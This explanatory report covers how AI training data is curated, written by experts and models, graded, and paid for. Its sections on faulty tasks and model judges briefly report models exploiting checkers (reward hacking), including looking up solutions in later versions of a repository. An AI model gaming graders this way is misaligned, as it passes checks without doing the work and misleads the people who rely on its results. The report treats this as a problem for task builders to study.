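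The explanation is that the classifier's score depends on how common a kind of text is among the seeds, divided by how common it is on the web. A page can therefore score well because it is unlike typical web text, even if few seeds resemble it closely. Filtering by this score mainly removes bad pages. The researchers also built a set of good text large enough to train on. Training on it directly gave 50.1% accuracy, while using it only as seeds for a second, stricter selection gave 53.8%. They conclude that classifier scores measure little besides how well text fits the usual tests.

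Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, chose training data by its similarity to benchmark questions. They compared 10 million web pages with more than 14,000 practice questions from ten standard benchmarks, and gave a page a high score if it was among the closest matches to at least one question. They then trained a fastText classifier to predict these scores for the rest of the crawl. To test the method, they trained over 500 models, using between 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP for each. Reaching a given average score on the ten benchmarks took 4.7 times as much compute without the method as with it. With the classifier from *DataComp-LM* instead, it took 1.8 times as much on one pool of web text and 2.5 times as much on another.

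The gains behind these averages varied widely between tests. On one of the pools, filtering raised the score by 10.4 points on ARC-Easy but only 1.8 on WinoGrande. The researchers suggest that filtering helps most where the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular documents, as with school science, and less where a skill can be learned from almost any text. The differences were larger when text was chosen to match a single test. A model trained on text that matched MMLU scored 53.0 on MMLU, while one trained on text that matched HellaSwag scored 28.7, barely above the 25 expected from guessing.

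### Do better scores mean a better model?

If curators choose text by its effect on test scores, the scores may rise without the model becoming much more useful. Mizrahi and colleagues found some evidence of this. The model whose training text matched the ten standard benchmarks did best on those ten, but it scored 44.2 on 39 other benchmarks, where a model trained on text chosen by the *DataComp-LM* classifier scored 46.3. FineWeb-Edu has a similar weakness. Penedo and colleagues found that it made models better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers, but worse at predicting Reddit, Twitter and the web in general.

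Mizrahi and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, selecting text to match the 39 other benchmarks and then testing the model on the standard ten. The model scored 65.0, compared with 63.3 for the unfiltered pool and 66.5 for text selected to match the ten themselves. So selecting for different benchmarks still produced about half of the 3.2-point improvement, and about two-thirds of the improvement on the second pool of web text. Leaked test questions do not seem to explain the gains either. When Li and colleagues removed passages that matched MMLU questions from their training text, the model's MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7.

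Curation therefore seems to improve models, but by less than the headline scores suggest. All of these tests are research benchmarks, and the Mizrahi team did not check whether the gains remain after post-training. Xie recommends choosing data without using some of the benchmarks, so that they can be kept for testing, though he notes that pretraining text is now so broad that it is hard to find anything a model has not seen.

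### Strict filters and repeated text

A strict filter leaves little text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto applied common filters to a sample of Common Crawl in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). Keeping only English left 28% of the tokens, a full set of rules left 13%, and deduplication followed by the *DataComp-LM* classifier left 2%. That classifier leaves 3.8 trillion tokens when applied to the whole 240-trillion-token pool. Large models now commonly train on 15 trillion or more, so a developer who wants that much text of this standard has to use the same text several times.

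A model learns less with each pass over the same text and starts to memorise it. Fang and colleagues trained models with 12.6 billion parameters on a total of 252 billion tokens. The average score was 0.550 out of 1 with fresh text throughout, and 0.489 with a tenth as much text repeated ten times. Doubling weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters and makes memorising harder, raised the score for repeated text to 0.523. With this change, ten passes over strictly filtered text gave better results than a single pass over a looser dataset ten times as large, except when there was too little distinct text for the size of the model. The researchers also expect the looser dataset to do better than heavy repetition if compute becomes much more plentiful than data, because a developer could then go over it a few times.

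The best filter therefore depends on the compute budget. Mizrahi and colleagues compared four levels of strictness. Keeping the top 3% of the text worked best below 10²¹ FLOP, and keeping the top 10% worked best around 10²² FLOP. They project that keeping the top 30% is best beyond 10²³ FLOP. The best share to keep grew by a factor of about 1.8 for every tenfold increase in compute. No model was trained on the same text twice, so repetition did not cause the shift. Larger models apparently learn more from varied text, even if some of it is poor.

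Mohri and colleagues asked which text is best if compute is unlimited. They trained models of many sizes on 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text and on five filtered versions of it, making as many passes as were useful. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, never did as well when trained on the raw text as when trained on most of the filtered versions. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the raw text eventually gave the best results. The team judged the models by how well they predicted three other collections of text, including FineWeb-Edu, so the comparison did not favour models that had merely learned to predict spam.

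Large models even tolerated junk text added on purpose. The researchers added web pages with the words in random order, and after enough training a 330-million-parameter model did better with most amounts of these pages than with none. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris", enough to suggest a connection. False statements would probably do more harm, but a search for pages related to four MMLU subjects found at least ten times as many that supported the right answer as contradicted it.

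Filtering can still be worthwhile today, because the compute needed for raw text to overtake filtered text rises as the pool grows. For the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers project that raw text would overtake rule-filtered text near 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. They extrapolated from pools of at most 10 billion tokens, so the projection could be far off. They also didn't test mixture-of-experts models or post-training. Still, if large models gain less from strict filtering than small ones, efficiency gains measured on small models will overstate the same filter's benefit to a frontier model.

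Better curation can also ease the shortage by keeping more text. In *CuraWeb* (2026), adding a model-based filter to a set of rules doubled the amount of text kept, with similar test scores. Other researchers are extending filters to more languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes a classifier for 17 languages, built using machine translation and the scores of English classifiers.

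### Rewriting text with a model

Curators can also have a language model rewrite the text they have. Nemotron-CC, a public dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, includes 1.9 trillion tokens of rewritten text. Web pages were first sorted by quality. A language model then rephrased the worst pages once, to clean them up, and the best pages in five different styles. Seeing the same facts in different words should teach a model trained on them more than seeing the same page five times.

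It is hard to tell how well rewriting text works by comparing finished datasets. In the experiments of Mizrahi and colleagues, a model trained on Nemotron-CC without further filtering scored 64.9, against 63.3 for a pool with no rewritten text. But the makers of the two datasets also removed duplicates in different ways. The researchers also could not remove test questions from Nemotron-CC, because the usual search for matching phrases misses questions that a model has reworded.

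*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) reports a more systematic test, with 48 training runs for each pairing of a dataset and a rewriting model. Some runs made up to 24 passes over the original text alone, and others used only rewrites. The formula fitted to the results includes a penalty for repetition that shrinks as rewrites replace more of the original text. The results were inconclusive on whether the penalty grows faster with each additional pass.

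Synthetic text works less well when a model writes it without source material. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay on training data, reports that when asked for short stories about a historic event, Anthropic's model Claude set three out of four at the Lighthouse of Alexandria. A dataset of millions of such stories would have very little variety, and on obscure subjects the model might invent most of the facts. Giving the model a source, such as a Wikipedia article, helps with both problems. Checking the output also helps when that's possible, for example by running code against a set of tests.

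Synthetic text also passes on some of the abilities of the model that wrote it. Part of any improvement may therefore come from the compute and human work that went into the older model. An efficiency gain measured only on the new model's training run doesn't account for those inputs.

Some material is missing from the web altogether. The essay points out that scientific papers report results but rarely the failed experiments, design choices or discussions with colleagues that led to them. Rewriting the papers cannot restore those steps, and if a model invented them, checking them would often require a real experiment.

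## What do human experts add after pretraining?

After pretraining, a model can continue almost any text, but it has had little practice at following instructions or completing tasks. Developers pay people to help teach these skills by producing some of what the web lacks, mainly demonstrations, ratings of answers, scoring rubrics, and simulated tasks with a checker. With each newer form, people write less for the model to copy and more about how to recognise success.

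### Demonstrations and ratings

OpenAI combined the first two forms in InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the company used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to requests, such as one for a short story about a bear at the beach. The model learned to imitate these answers in supervised fine-tuning, which used about 13,000 prompts. Contractors also wrote some of the prompts, because few customers were sending instructions of this kind yet.

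Contractors also ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one sitting yields many comparisons. OpenAI used them to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The scores are meant to predict which of two answers, A or B, a contractor would prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

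Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' choices as probable as possible. In the last stage, InstructGPT answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model could score any number of new answers without further human work. A penalty kept InstructGPT close to the version trained on demonstrations, because it might otherwise have drifted towards answers that the reward model overrated.

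The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. A separate group who had produced none of the data had similar preferences. But two contractors agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time, which limits how much a model can learn from such ratings.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how few demonstrations would be enough. They trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples and used no ratings. They took 750 examples from question-and-answer forums and similar sites, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing dataset. Human judges found the model's answers as good as GPT-4's, or better, in 43% of cases. The judges also tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. In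 tests on a smaller model, varied prompts and carefully chosen answers helped, but adding more examples of the same kind did not.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that a few demonstrations can teach it how to present what it knows. Their evidence came mostly from chat. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared the LIMA examples with 1,000 examples of a single task, and the task-specific examples worked far better for school mathematics and multi-step questions. A thousand examples may therefore be enough to teach a chatbot's style, but which examples work best depends on the skill being taught.

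### Answers a program can check

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek went further and trained a model to reason without any demonstrations. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers describe an experimental model, R1-Zero, which made 16 attempts at each question. A program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against a set of tests. A correct attempt earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a further reward for using the required format. The training method then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

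advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Ignoring the format reward, suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the text of the correct attempts more probable and that of the wrong ones less so. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to training.

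During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nobody had shown it how to reason, but it began to write longer solutions and check its own work.

The training still depended on a lot of human work. The question set for the released model, R1, included about 26,000 problems in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, many of them from exams, contests and websites. The pretraining text also contained a lot of mathematics and code, including answers that OpenAI's models had written. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. To fix this in R1, annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model produced more in the same style, and annotators checked the results. DeepSeek could train with few new demonstrations of reasoning only in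 subjects that already had many questions with known answers.

### Scoring rubrics

Many professional tasks have no single correct answer. Good medical advice can take many forms, and one omission can make an answer dangerous. For such tasks, an expert can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. A language model then checks whether an answer meets each one. The reward is usually the share of criteria met, sometimes weighted by importance.

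A preference rating records which answer someone liked better, while a rubric also records the reasons, so a judge can apply it to answers the expert has never seen. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tried this in medicine and science, with 7 to 20 criteria per question, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Human-written rubrics were scarce, so the researchers had language models write them from reference answers. Experts have since written more rubrics. *RAR^2* (2026) used physicians' rubrics for 5,000 medical conversations and 1,100 tasks that experts in finance and law had written.

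Rubrics can also help where a program can check the answer. A model sometimes reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a rubric can penalise the faulty steps. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which combining rubric scores with program checks worked better than using either alone.

### Building an environment

The newest form of human input is a simulated workplace. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, define a reinforcement learning environment as the actions a model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the surroundings that determine what happens next. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. One environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, may support hundreds of tasks.

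Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *DAYJOB*, describe a finance task in enough detail to show how the parts fit together. The data company Surge AI made it for testing models and asks developers not to train on it, but training tasks have the same parts. A builder would go through these steps:

1. Choose the job. An employee at a fund administrator asks whether anything should stop the first reports going to a new client that day. The request doesn't mention that someone has entered a share price in South African cents as if it were in rand. A holding worth about $260,000 therefore appears to be worth $26 million.
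2. Write the starting files. There are 13, including the firm's rules on price sources, price and exchange-rate files, exported reports and two emails. The typed table in one email gives the currency as rand, and only the attached screenshot shows that the price is in cents. The files have to contain everything needed to find the error.
3. Write the checker. This one is a rubric of 20 yes-or-no criteria. The memo must put the overstatement at about $25.7 million, with a small tolerance, and advise holding back the reports until someone has corrected the price. It must not raise a false alarm about another share, whose price is correct after a stock split.
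4. Test for loopholes. The builder tries out bad solutions that might still score well. A memo that questioned every price would catch the real error, so the rubric needs criteria against false alarms. The pass mark matters as well. A memo that finds the error but would release the reports before anyone has corrected it can meet 19 of the 20 criteria, and would pass at a threshold of 95%.
5. Set the difficulty. The builder has a current model attempt the task many times. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70%. If a model never succeeds, a second expert can try the task without seeing the solution, to show that it is possible.

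The lower limit exists because training compares attempts within a group. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 72% chance of having no successes. With 64 attempts, the chance is still 27%. Partial credit reduces this problem because two failed attempts can meet different numbers of criteria.

The right difficulty for a task also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 met every criterion in 23.9% of its attempts at the DAYJOB finance tasks, but the median among 30 model configurations was 2.5%. So builders have to keep replacing tasks as models improve.

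Writing such tasks is slow. *FinEvo-Bench* (2026) reports about 1,200 person-hours for 20 groups of six finance tasks, or about ten hours per task. The work included removing personal details from real cases, preparing reference answers and having a second expert try each rubric on all six tasks in its group. Because the tasks in each group shared a rubric, a task built on its own would probably take longer.

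The people who write the tasks usually have experience in the job. The DAYJOB writers included a senior portfolio manager and a paediatric endocrinologist, and each task went through three layers of review. Engineers build the software around the tasks. The laboratories do some of the work themselves, but much of it goes to data companies. One, Mercor, pays 30,000 contractors each day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Barber and Denain's interviewees had less trouble finding experts than managing them, which includes making sure that contractors don't use a language model to do the work.

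### Why mathematics and code came first

Checking a numerical answer takes almost no effort, and DeepSeek could do it with simple rules for tens of thousands of problems. Even in mathematics, its researchers left out proofs because proofs were hard to check.

Software projects already contain many of the parts of a reinforcement learning environment. A public repository often includes a description of a bug, the code before and after the repair, and tests that show whether the repair works. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* counts 28 million public repositories and 500 million merged changes a year. Some tests take a long time to run, which is why DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering.

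*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates occupational tasks by how feasible it is to build a training environment for them. Its scoring instructions treat reinforcement learning as most effective where a program can check the outcome and simulate the setting. Subjective tasks also count as feasible if someone can divide them into checkable criteria, which in most professions requires an expert.

Law, finance and medicine leave fewer usable records. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on AI data companies, notes that a lawyer revising a contract makes many choices that never appear on the public web. Some data companies buy the emails and business records of bankrupt firms to make their simulated offices realistic. These records show what employees did but seldom why, so the companies still need people who have done the work to explain what makes a decision good.

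A medical task in *DAYJOB* shows how much can depend on expert knowledge. A clinician asks for a review of the laboratory results before sending home a patient with what seems to be a clear case of Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis. The chart also mentions slightly slurred speech and neck pain after moving furniture, so the rubric requires ruling out a tear in an artery before discharge. Someone without medical training would be unlikely to think of that criterion, and no program could derive it from the request.

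### Does training in one field help in others?

The evidence is mixed on whether skills that a model learns in one field carry over to others. If they carried over freely, developers could train on cheap mathematics problems and pay for very little expert work.

Skills carry over between similar kinds of work. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on 1,000 customer-support tasks at a fictional computer-parts shop, with expert rubrics for each. The share of new tasks from the same shop that it fully completed rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. Its scores on three outside tests of tool use also rose, by 4.5 to 7.4 points. However, one of these tests covered retail customer service, and none covered a distant field such as law or medicine. Surge AI, which ran the study, sells environments.

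Reinforcement learning on one kind of task sometimes improves small models at another. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8%, although the model remained poor at the games. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training on ordinary chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did. The choice of prompts and rewards mattered more for open-ended tasks than for mathematics and code. The study's main models had only 4 or 8 billion parameters and answered without extended reasoning. Both results may partly reflect abilities from pretraining that almost any reinforcement learning would bring out.

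DeepSeek's results with R1 suggest that gains in one skill carry over only partly, even to related skills. Training on reasoning problems greatly improved performance in competition mathematics but had little effect on AlpacaEval, a test of how well people like a chatbot's answers. That score rose from 62% to 88% in the last stage of training, which added general prompts and a reward model. R1 was also strong at competition programming but hardly better than its predecessor at repairing real software.

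People who buy or build tasks seem to expect limited transfer. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but improve other capabilities less than other kinds of task do. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* goes further and reports no notable signs of generalisation beyond the training data, but that is too strong given the gains on outside tests. The experiments fit the narrower conclusion that training transfers well to similar tasks and unpredictably to distant ones, so a developer who wants reliable legal work still has good reason to pay lawyers.

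### Faulty tasks

Even tasks that experts have reviewed can contain serious mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is a test in which models repair bugs in real open-source software. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems, then keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The rate for all 500 is probably lower because the audit covered only these harder problems, but the faulty ones it found alone make up about 16% of the full set.

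The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one case, the tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description. Many correct repairs failed because they used a different name or didn't need the function. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests covered features that the description left out. One description explained a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

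OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a detail from the release notes of a later version of the software.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company estimates that about 30% of the tasks are faulty and withdraws its recommendation. Some of the faulty tasks had tests that were too loose rather than too strict, so an incomplete repair could pass.

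Faults like these do more damage in training than in testing. When a test is too strict, good attempts fail along with bad ones, and the model learns either nothing or how to guess unstated details. Training on a test that is too loose reinforces incomplete work. A model may also learn to exploit the checker, which researchers call reward hacking. In coding tasks, models have looked up the solution in later versions of the repository. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which used 147 environments, found problems in nearly all the publicly available ones, including reward hacking, incomplete instructions and missing solutions.

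A bad task also wastes compute. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, calculated that 64 attempts at one long task would soon use 32 million tokens in a single training run. They predicted that laboratories would turn from mass-produced tasks to fewer, carefully made ones. Their company, Mechanize, builds such tasks, so it had an interest in the prediction. Practice in 2026 was more varied than they predicted. *Avalon-M1*, for example, used 2.2 million tasks, about 15,000 per environment, which is far too many for experts to have written each by hand.

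### Tasks and grades written by models

Language models now do much of this work. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes AI agents that build simulated workplaces, explore them and write tasks suited to the files and tools they find. The system refines the rubrics over several rounds and tests them with solutions that look correct but don't complete the task. It also checks for unwanted changes to unrelated files. This produced thousands of environments, far more than the FinEvo-Bench experts could have written at ten hours per task. Laboratories also have simpler ways to get more data from human work. Huxiu reports that a developer may buy 100,000 examples and vary them to make 300,000.

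Developers can trust model-written material most when they can check it against something people have made. DeepSeek had a language model write test cases for more than 7,000 programming-contest problems, then ran earlier contestants' programs on them. It removed test cases that correct programs failed and kept those that exposed mistakes in incorrect ones. A new legal or medical task has no such archive of correct and incorrect solutions, so an expert has to judge the rubric directly.

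Models can also help find faulty tasks. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, AI agents investigated suspect problems by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 faulty tasks, while a separate review by human engineers found 249. The engineers were more than twice as likely to report tests that were too loose.

Models can agree closely with human judges on ordinary answers. In the *LIMA* study, GPT-4 agreed with human judges about 78% of the time, roughly as often as they agreed with each other. This agreement is weaker evidence for using a model as a judge in training, because training pushes a model toward whatever answers the judge rewards, including those it rewards by mistake. DeepSeek avoided model-based rewards for reasoning tasks because they were vulnerable to reward hacking. It had no reliable rule for scoring answers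 to general prompts, so it used model-based rewards for those, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

Newer judges can check more of an answer against the task's own materials. The judge for *DAYJOB* can open the files, run code and recalculate figures, and it has to give evidence for each verdict. It can check whether a memo gives the correct dollar amount of an overstatement, but it relies on the expert's decision that the reports should wait.

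## How much is spent on people and human-made data?

Frontier laboratories spend several times as much on compute as on staff, and probably much less on buying data than on either. Until recently, nearly all the evidence came from leaks. In October 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public, which required it to disclose its costs in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The published totals still mix research costs with other business costs, so estimates of research budgets have to combine company accounts with press reports.

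### Anthropic's costs in 2026

*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operating expenses were about $17 billion in the first half of 2026. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $8.95 billion (53%), up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Personnel accounted for $3.15 billion (19%), and sales, marketing and partnerships for about the same amount.

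Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). If it had employed that many people throughout the first half, its personnel costs for that period would equal about $1.2 million per employee a year. The true average was probably higher, because the company was growing fast and would have had fewer employees in the spring. Neither the headcount nor the personnel costs separate researchers from other staff, such as lawyers and salespeople.

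According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, an amendment of 2 November added figures for the third quarter, when compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion. That is more than in the previous six months combined, partly because of higher prices. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that it had bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, which costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts.

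Compute will probably take a still larger share of Anthropic's budget. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts the company's 2023 compute bill at $433 million. Anthropic has now signed commitments worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, which is about eleven times Anthropic's annual personnel costs at the early-2026 rate.

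### How much of OpenAI's compute went to research?

Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on "research compute". The same reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1.8 billion for running models for customers, according to Epoch AI. Most of the company's research computing was counted as training compute, so comparing salaries with "research compute" alone understates how much more it spent on computing for research than on people.

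Training compute includes much more than training released models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion of compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for trial runs, basic research and synthetic data. On this estimate, research and development compute cost about seven times as much as salaries, rather than 1.4 times. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI spread over several years, which may be why Epoch AI's estimate is higher than the sum of the reported training and research figures.

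If nine dollars in ten are spent finding out what works, a competitor who learns this from a published paper or a new employee can build a similar model for much less.

OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, including about $19 billion for research and development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last year*. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained the accounts, and the *Financial Times* confirmed them. The research total includes compute and other costs, such as staff. Cape Fear Advisors report in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. That fits a separate figure from Epoch AI, which says OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026, roughly triple the year before. This implies that OpenAI spent about $17 billion on compute in 2025.

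Staff used to account for a larger share of costs. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that research staff, counting their equity, made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. Anthropic's 19% is not directly comparable, because its total includes marketing and serving customers, and its personnel costs cover the whole company. But those personnel costs were only about a third of its compute costs, so spending on compute has probably grown faster than spending on staff, despite the nine-figure offers companies have made to a few researchers.

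### The trade in human-made data

No frontier laboratory publishes its spending on data, so the best evidence comes from the companies that sell it. Mercor, which hires professionals to write tasks and grade answers, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. The Information obtained the financial document that gives this figure, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026) summarises it in Chinese. Model developers together provided about 91% of the revenue, or roughly $560 million. Anthropic alone spent sixteen times that amount on compute in the same six months.

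Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, or about $410 million for the half-year and $2.3 million a day. It reportedly pays 30,000 people each day, which works out to about $75 each. Most of them must therefore work short hours or for low rates, so the number of contractors is a poor measure of the amount of expert work. The share of revenue Mercor keeps, its gross margin, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects 46% next year. If the margin rises as expected, laboratories could spend more on data without getting more hours of expert work.

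Figures for Mercor's main competitors are older. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge AI, which made the DAYJOB tasks, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, and that Scale AI had $870 million. Meta then bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion, and some of Scale's other customers left. The competitors' 2024 figures and Mercor's 2026 figures don't show which company is now the largest.

Even on a generous estimate, laboratories spend far less on human-made data than on compute. If they spent five times as much on such data in the first half of 2026 as they paid Mercor, the total would be $2.8 billion. Anthropic's compute and half of OpenAI's planned compute budget for the year add up to about $34 billion, more than ten times as much, even without counting Google, Meta and other laboratories. Laboratories do make large data purchases, though. The Information reported in September 2025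 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year.

The people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly mentioned prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and occasionally far more. That range is plausible for expert work, since ten hours at $100 an hour would cost $1,000. Training on a task can cost about as much as buying it. Erdil and colleagues calculated that 64 long attempts at a task would use 32 million tokens, which would cost $320 to $1,600 at the $10 to $50 per million tokens that Anthropic charges customers for its models' output. A laboratory pays less than that for its own compute, but it may also use the task more than once.

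The figures below cover different things and should not be added up:

| Company and period | What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | All personnel | $3.15 billion | Franzen |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Compute and infrastructure for all uses | $8.95 billion | Franzen |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Compute and infrastructure for all uses | $9.86 billion | Sacra |
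| Anthropic, 2025 | Training models | $4.1 billion | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Salaries | About $0.7 billion | Press reports |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Research and development compute | About $5 billion | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Research and development of all kinds | About $19 billion | The Decoder |
| Mercor, first half of 2026 | Revenue, mostly from model developers | $0.61 billion | 茄子 |
| Surge AI, 2024 | Revenue | Over $1 billion | Reuters |
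| Scale AI, 2024 | Revenue | $0.87 billion | Reuters |

### What the accounts leave out or mix together

Leaving out stock-based pay can make a laboratory's staff look much cheaper than they are. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, but reported an "adjusted" profit of $1.62 billion. The $2.3 billion difference consists of shares given to staff and non-cash charitable donations. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an adjusted margin of 15% for that quarter, which implies an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, compared with an operating loss of $567 million. About $2.0 billion of that gap came from a programme that matches employees' donations, and most of the remaining $1.1 billion was probably stock-based pay. An estimate of staff pay therefore needs to add stock to cash salaries without also counting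 the donations.

Shares are also hard to value. Under American accounting rules, companies generally record a stock award at its value on the day they grant it. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026. An award worth $1 million on the first date would have been worth up to about $16 million on the second, ignoring the new shares the company issued in between. Researchers comparing job offers consider what the shares might be worth later, so the recorded cost can greatly understate what it takes to hire or keep them.

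Spending on research compute is hard to separate from the cost of serving customers because both use the same kinds of chips, often under the same contracts. Sacra notes that Anthropic's compute line includes spending beyond serving customers, but the line doesn't show how much. Epoch AI uses a press report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, about 42% of its expected total costs of $9.7 billion. Epoch AI could not separate the company's staff costs. The 42% share may not hold for 2026, since revenue has grown more than tenfold in a year and serving customers now takes much more compute.

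Spending on data appears under several headings. If a laboratory buys a task from Mercor, the cost is a payment to an outside supplier, but if its own engineers build the task, the cost is part of the wage bill. When a model writes the task, or a classifier filters a web crawl, most of the cost is compute, and Epoch AI counts synthetic data as part of OpenAI's research compute. A laboratory could therefore spend less on outside data while putting more effort into data overall. Companies that sell data are also changing, and in July 2026 Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that designs reinforcement learning environments.

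The largest omission from the accounts is the labour behind text that laboratories did not pay anyone to write. Fifteen trillion tokens, a common amount for pretraining, is roughly 11 trillion words. At ten cents a word, commissioning that much new writing would cost $1.1 trillion, more than all of Anthropic's compute commitments. The text is worth much less than that to a laboratory, since it includes spam that nobody would commission. Lawsuits have led companies to pay for some of the text. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion. This was about $3,000 a book, but the sum settled a legal claim and is a poor guide to what a licence would cost.

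### Why a small budget share can hide a large contribution

A laboratory that spends 3% of its budget on data may owe a different share of its progress to data. A sensible buyer keeps buying an input until the next unit is worth no more than its price. Spending therefore reflects the price and the usefulness of the last units bought, but the first units may have been worth far more.

A standard formula from economics shows how large the difference can be. Suppose progress depends on compute K, labour L and data D:

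progress = A × Kᵃ × Lᵇ × Dᶜ

A is a constant, and the exponents a, b and c add up to 1. A laboratory that wants the most progress for its money will then spend a fraction c of its budget on data. If c is 0.03, doubling the amount of data raises progress by only about 2%, and losing 99% of the data lowers it by about 13%, but with no data at all, progress is zero. The budget share can therefore be used to predict the effect of small changes in an input, but it is almost no help in predicting what would happen without that input.

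In this formula the share stays the same whatever data costs, which is unlikely in practice. If a laboratory buys 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each, and then the price halves and it buys 15,000, its spending falls from $10 million to $7.5 million even though it buys 50% more tasks. Spending can also rise faster than the quantity bought, as it did for some of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026, when the company paid extra for capacity at short notice. How budgets respond to prices depends on how easily a laboratory can replace one input with another, which economists have tried to estimate from spending figures like these.

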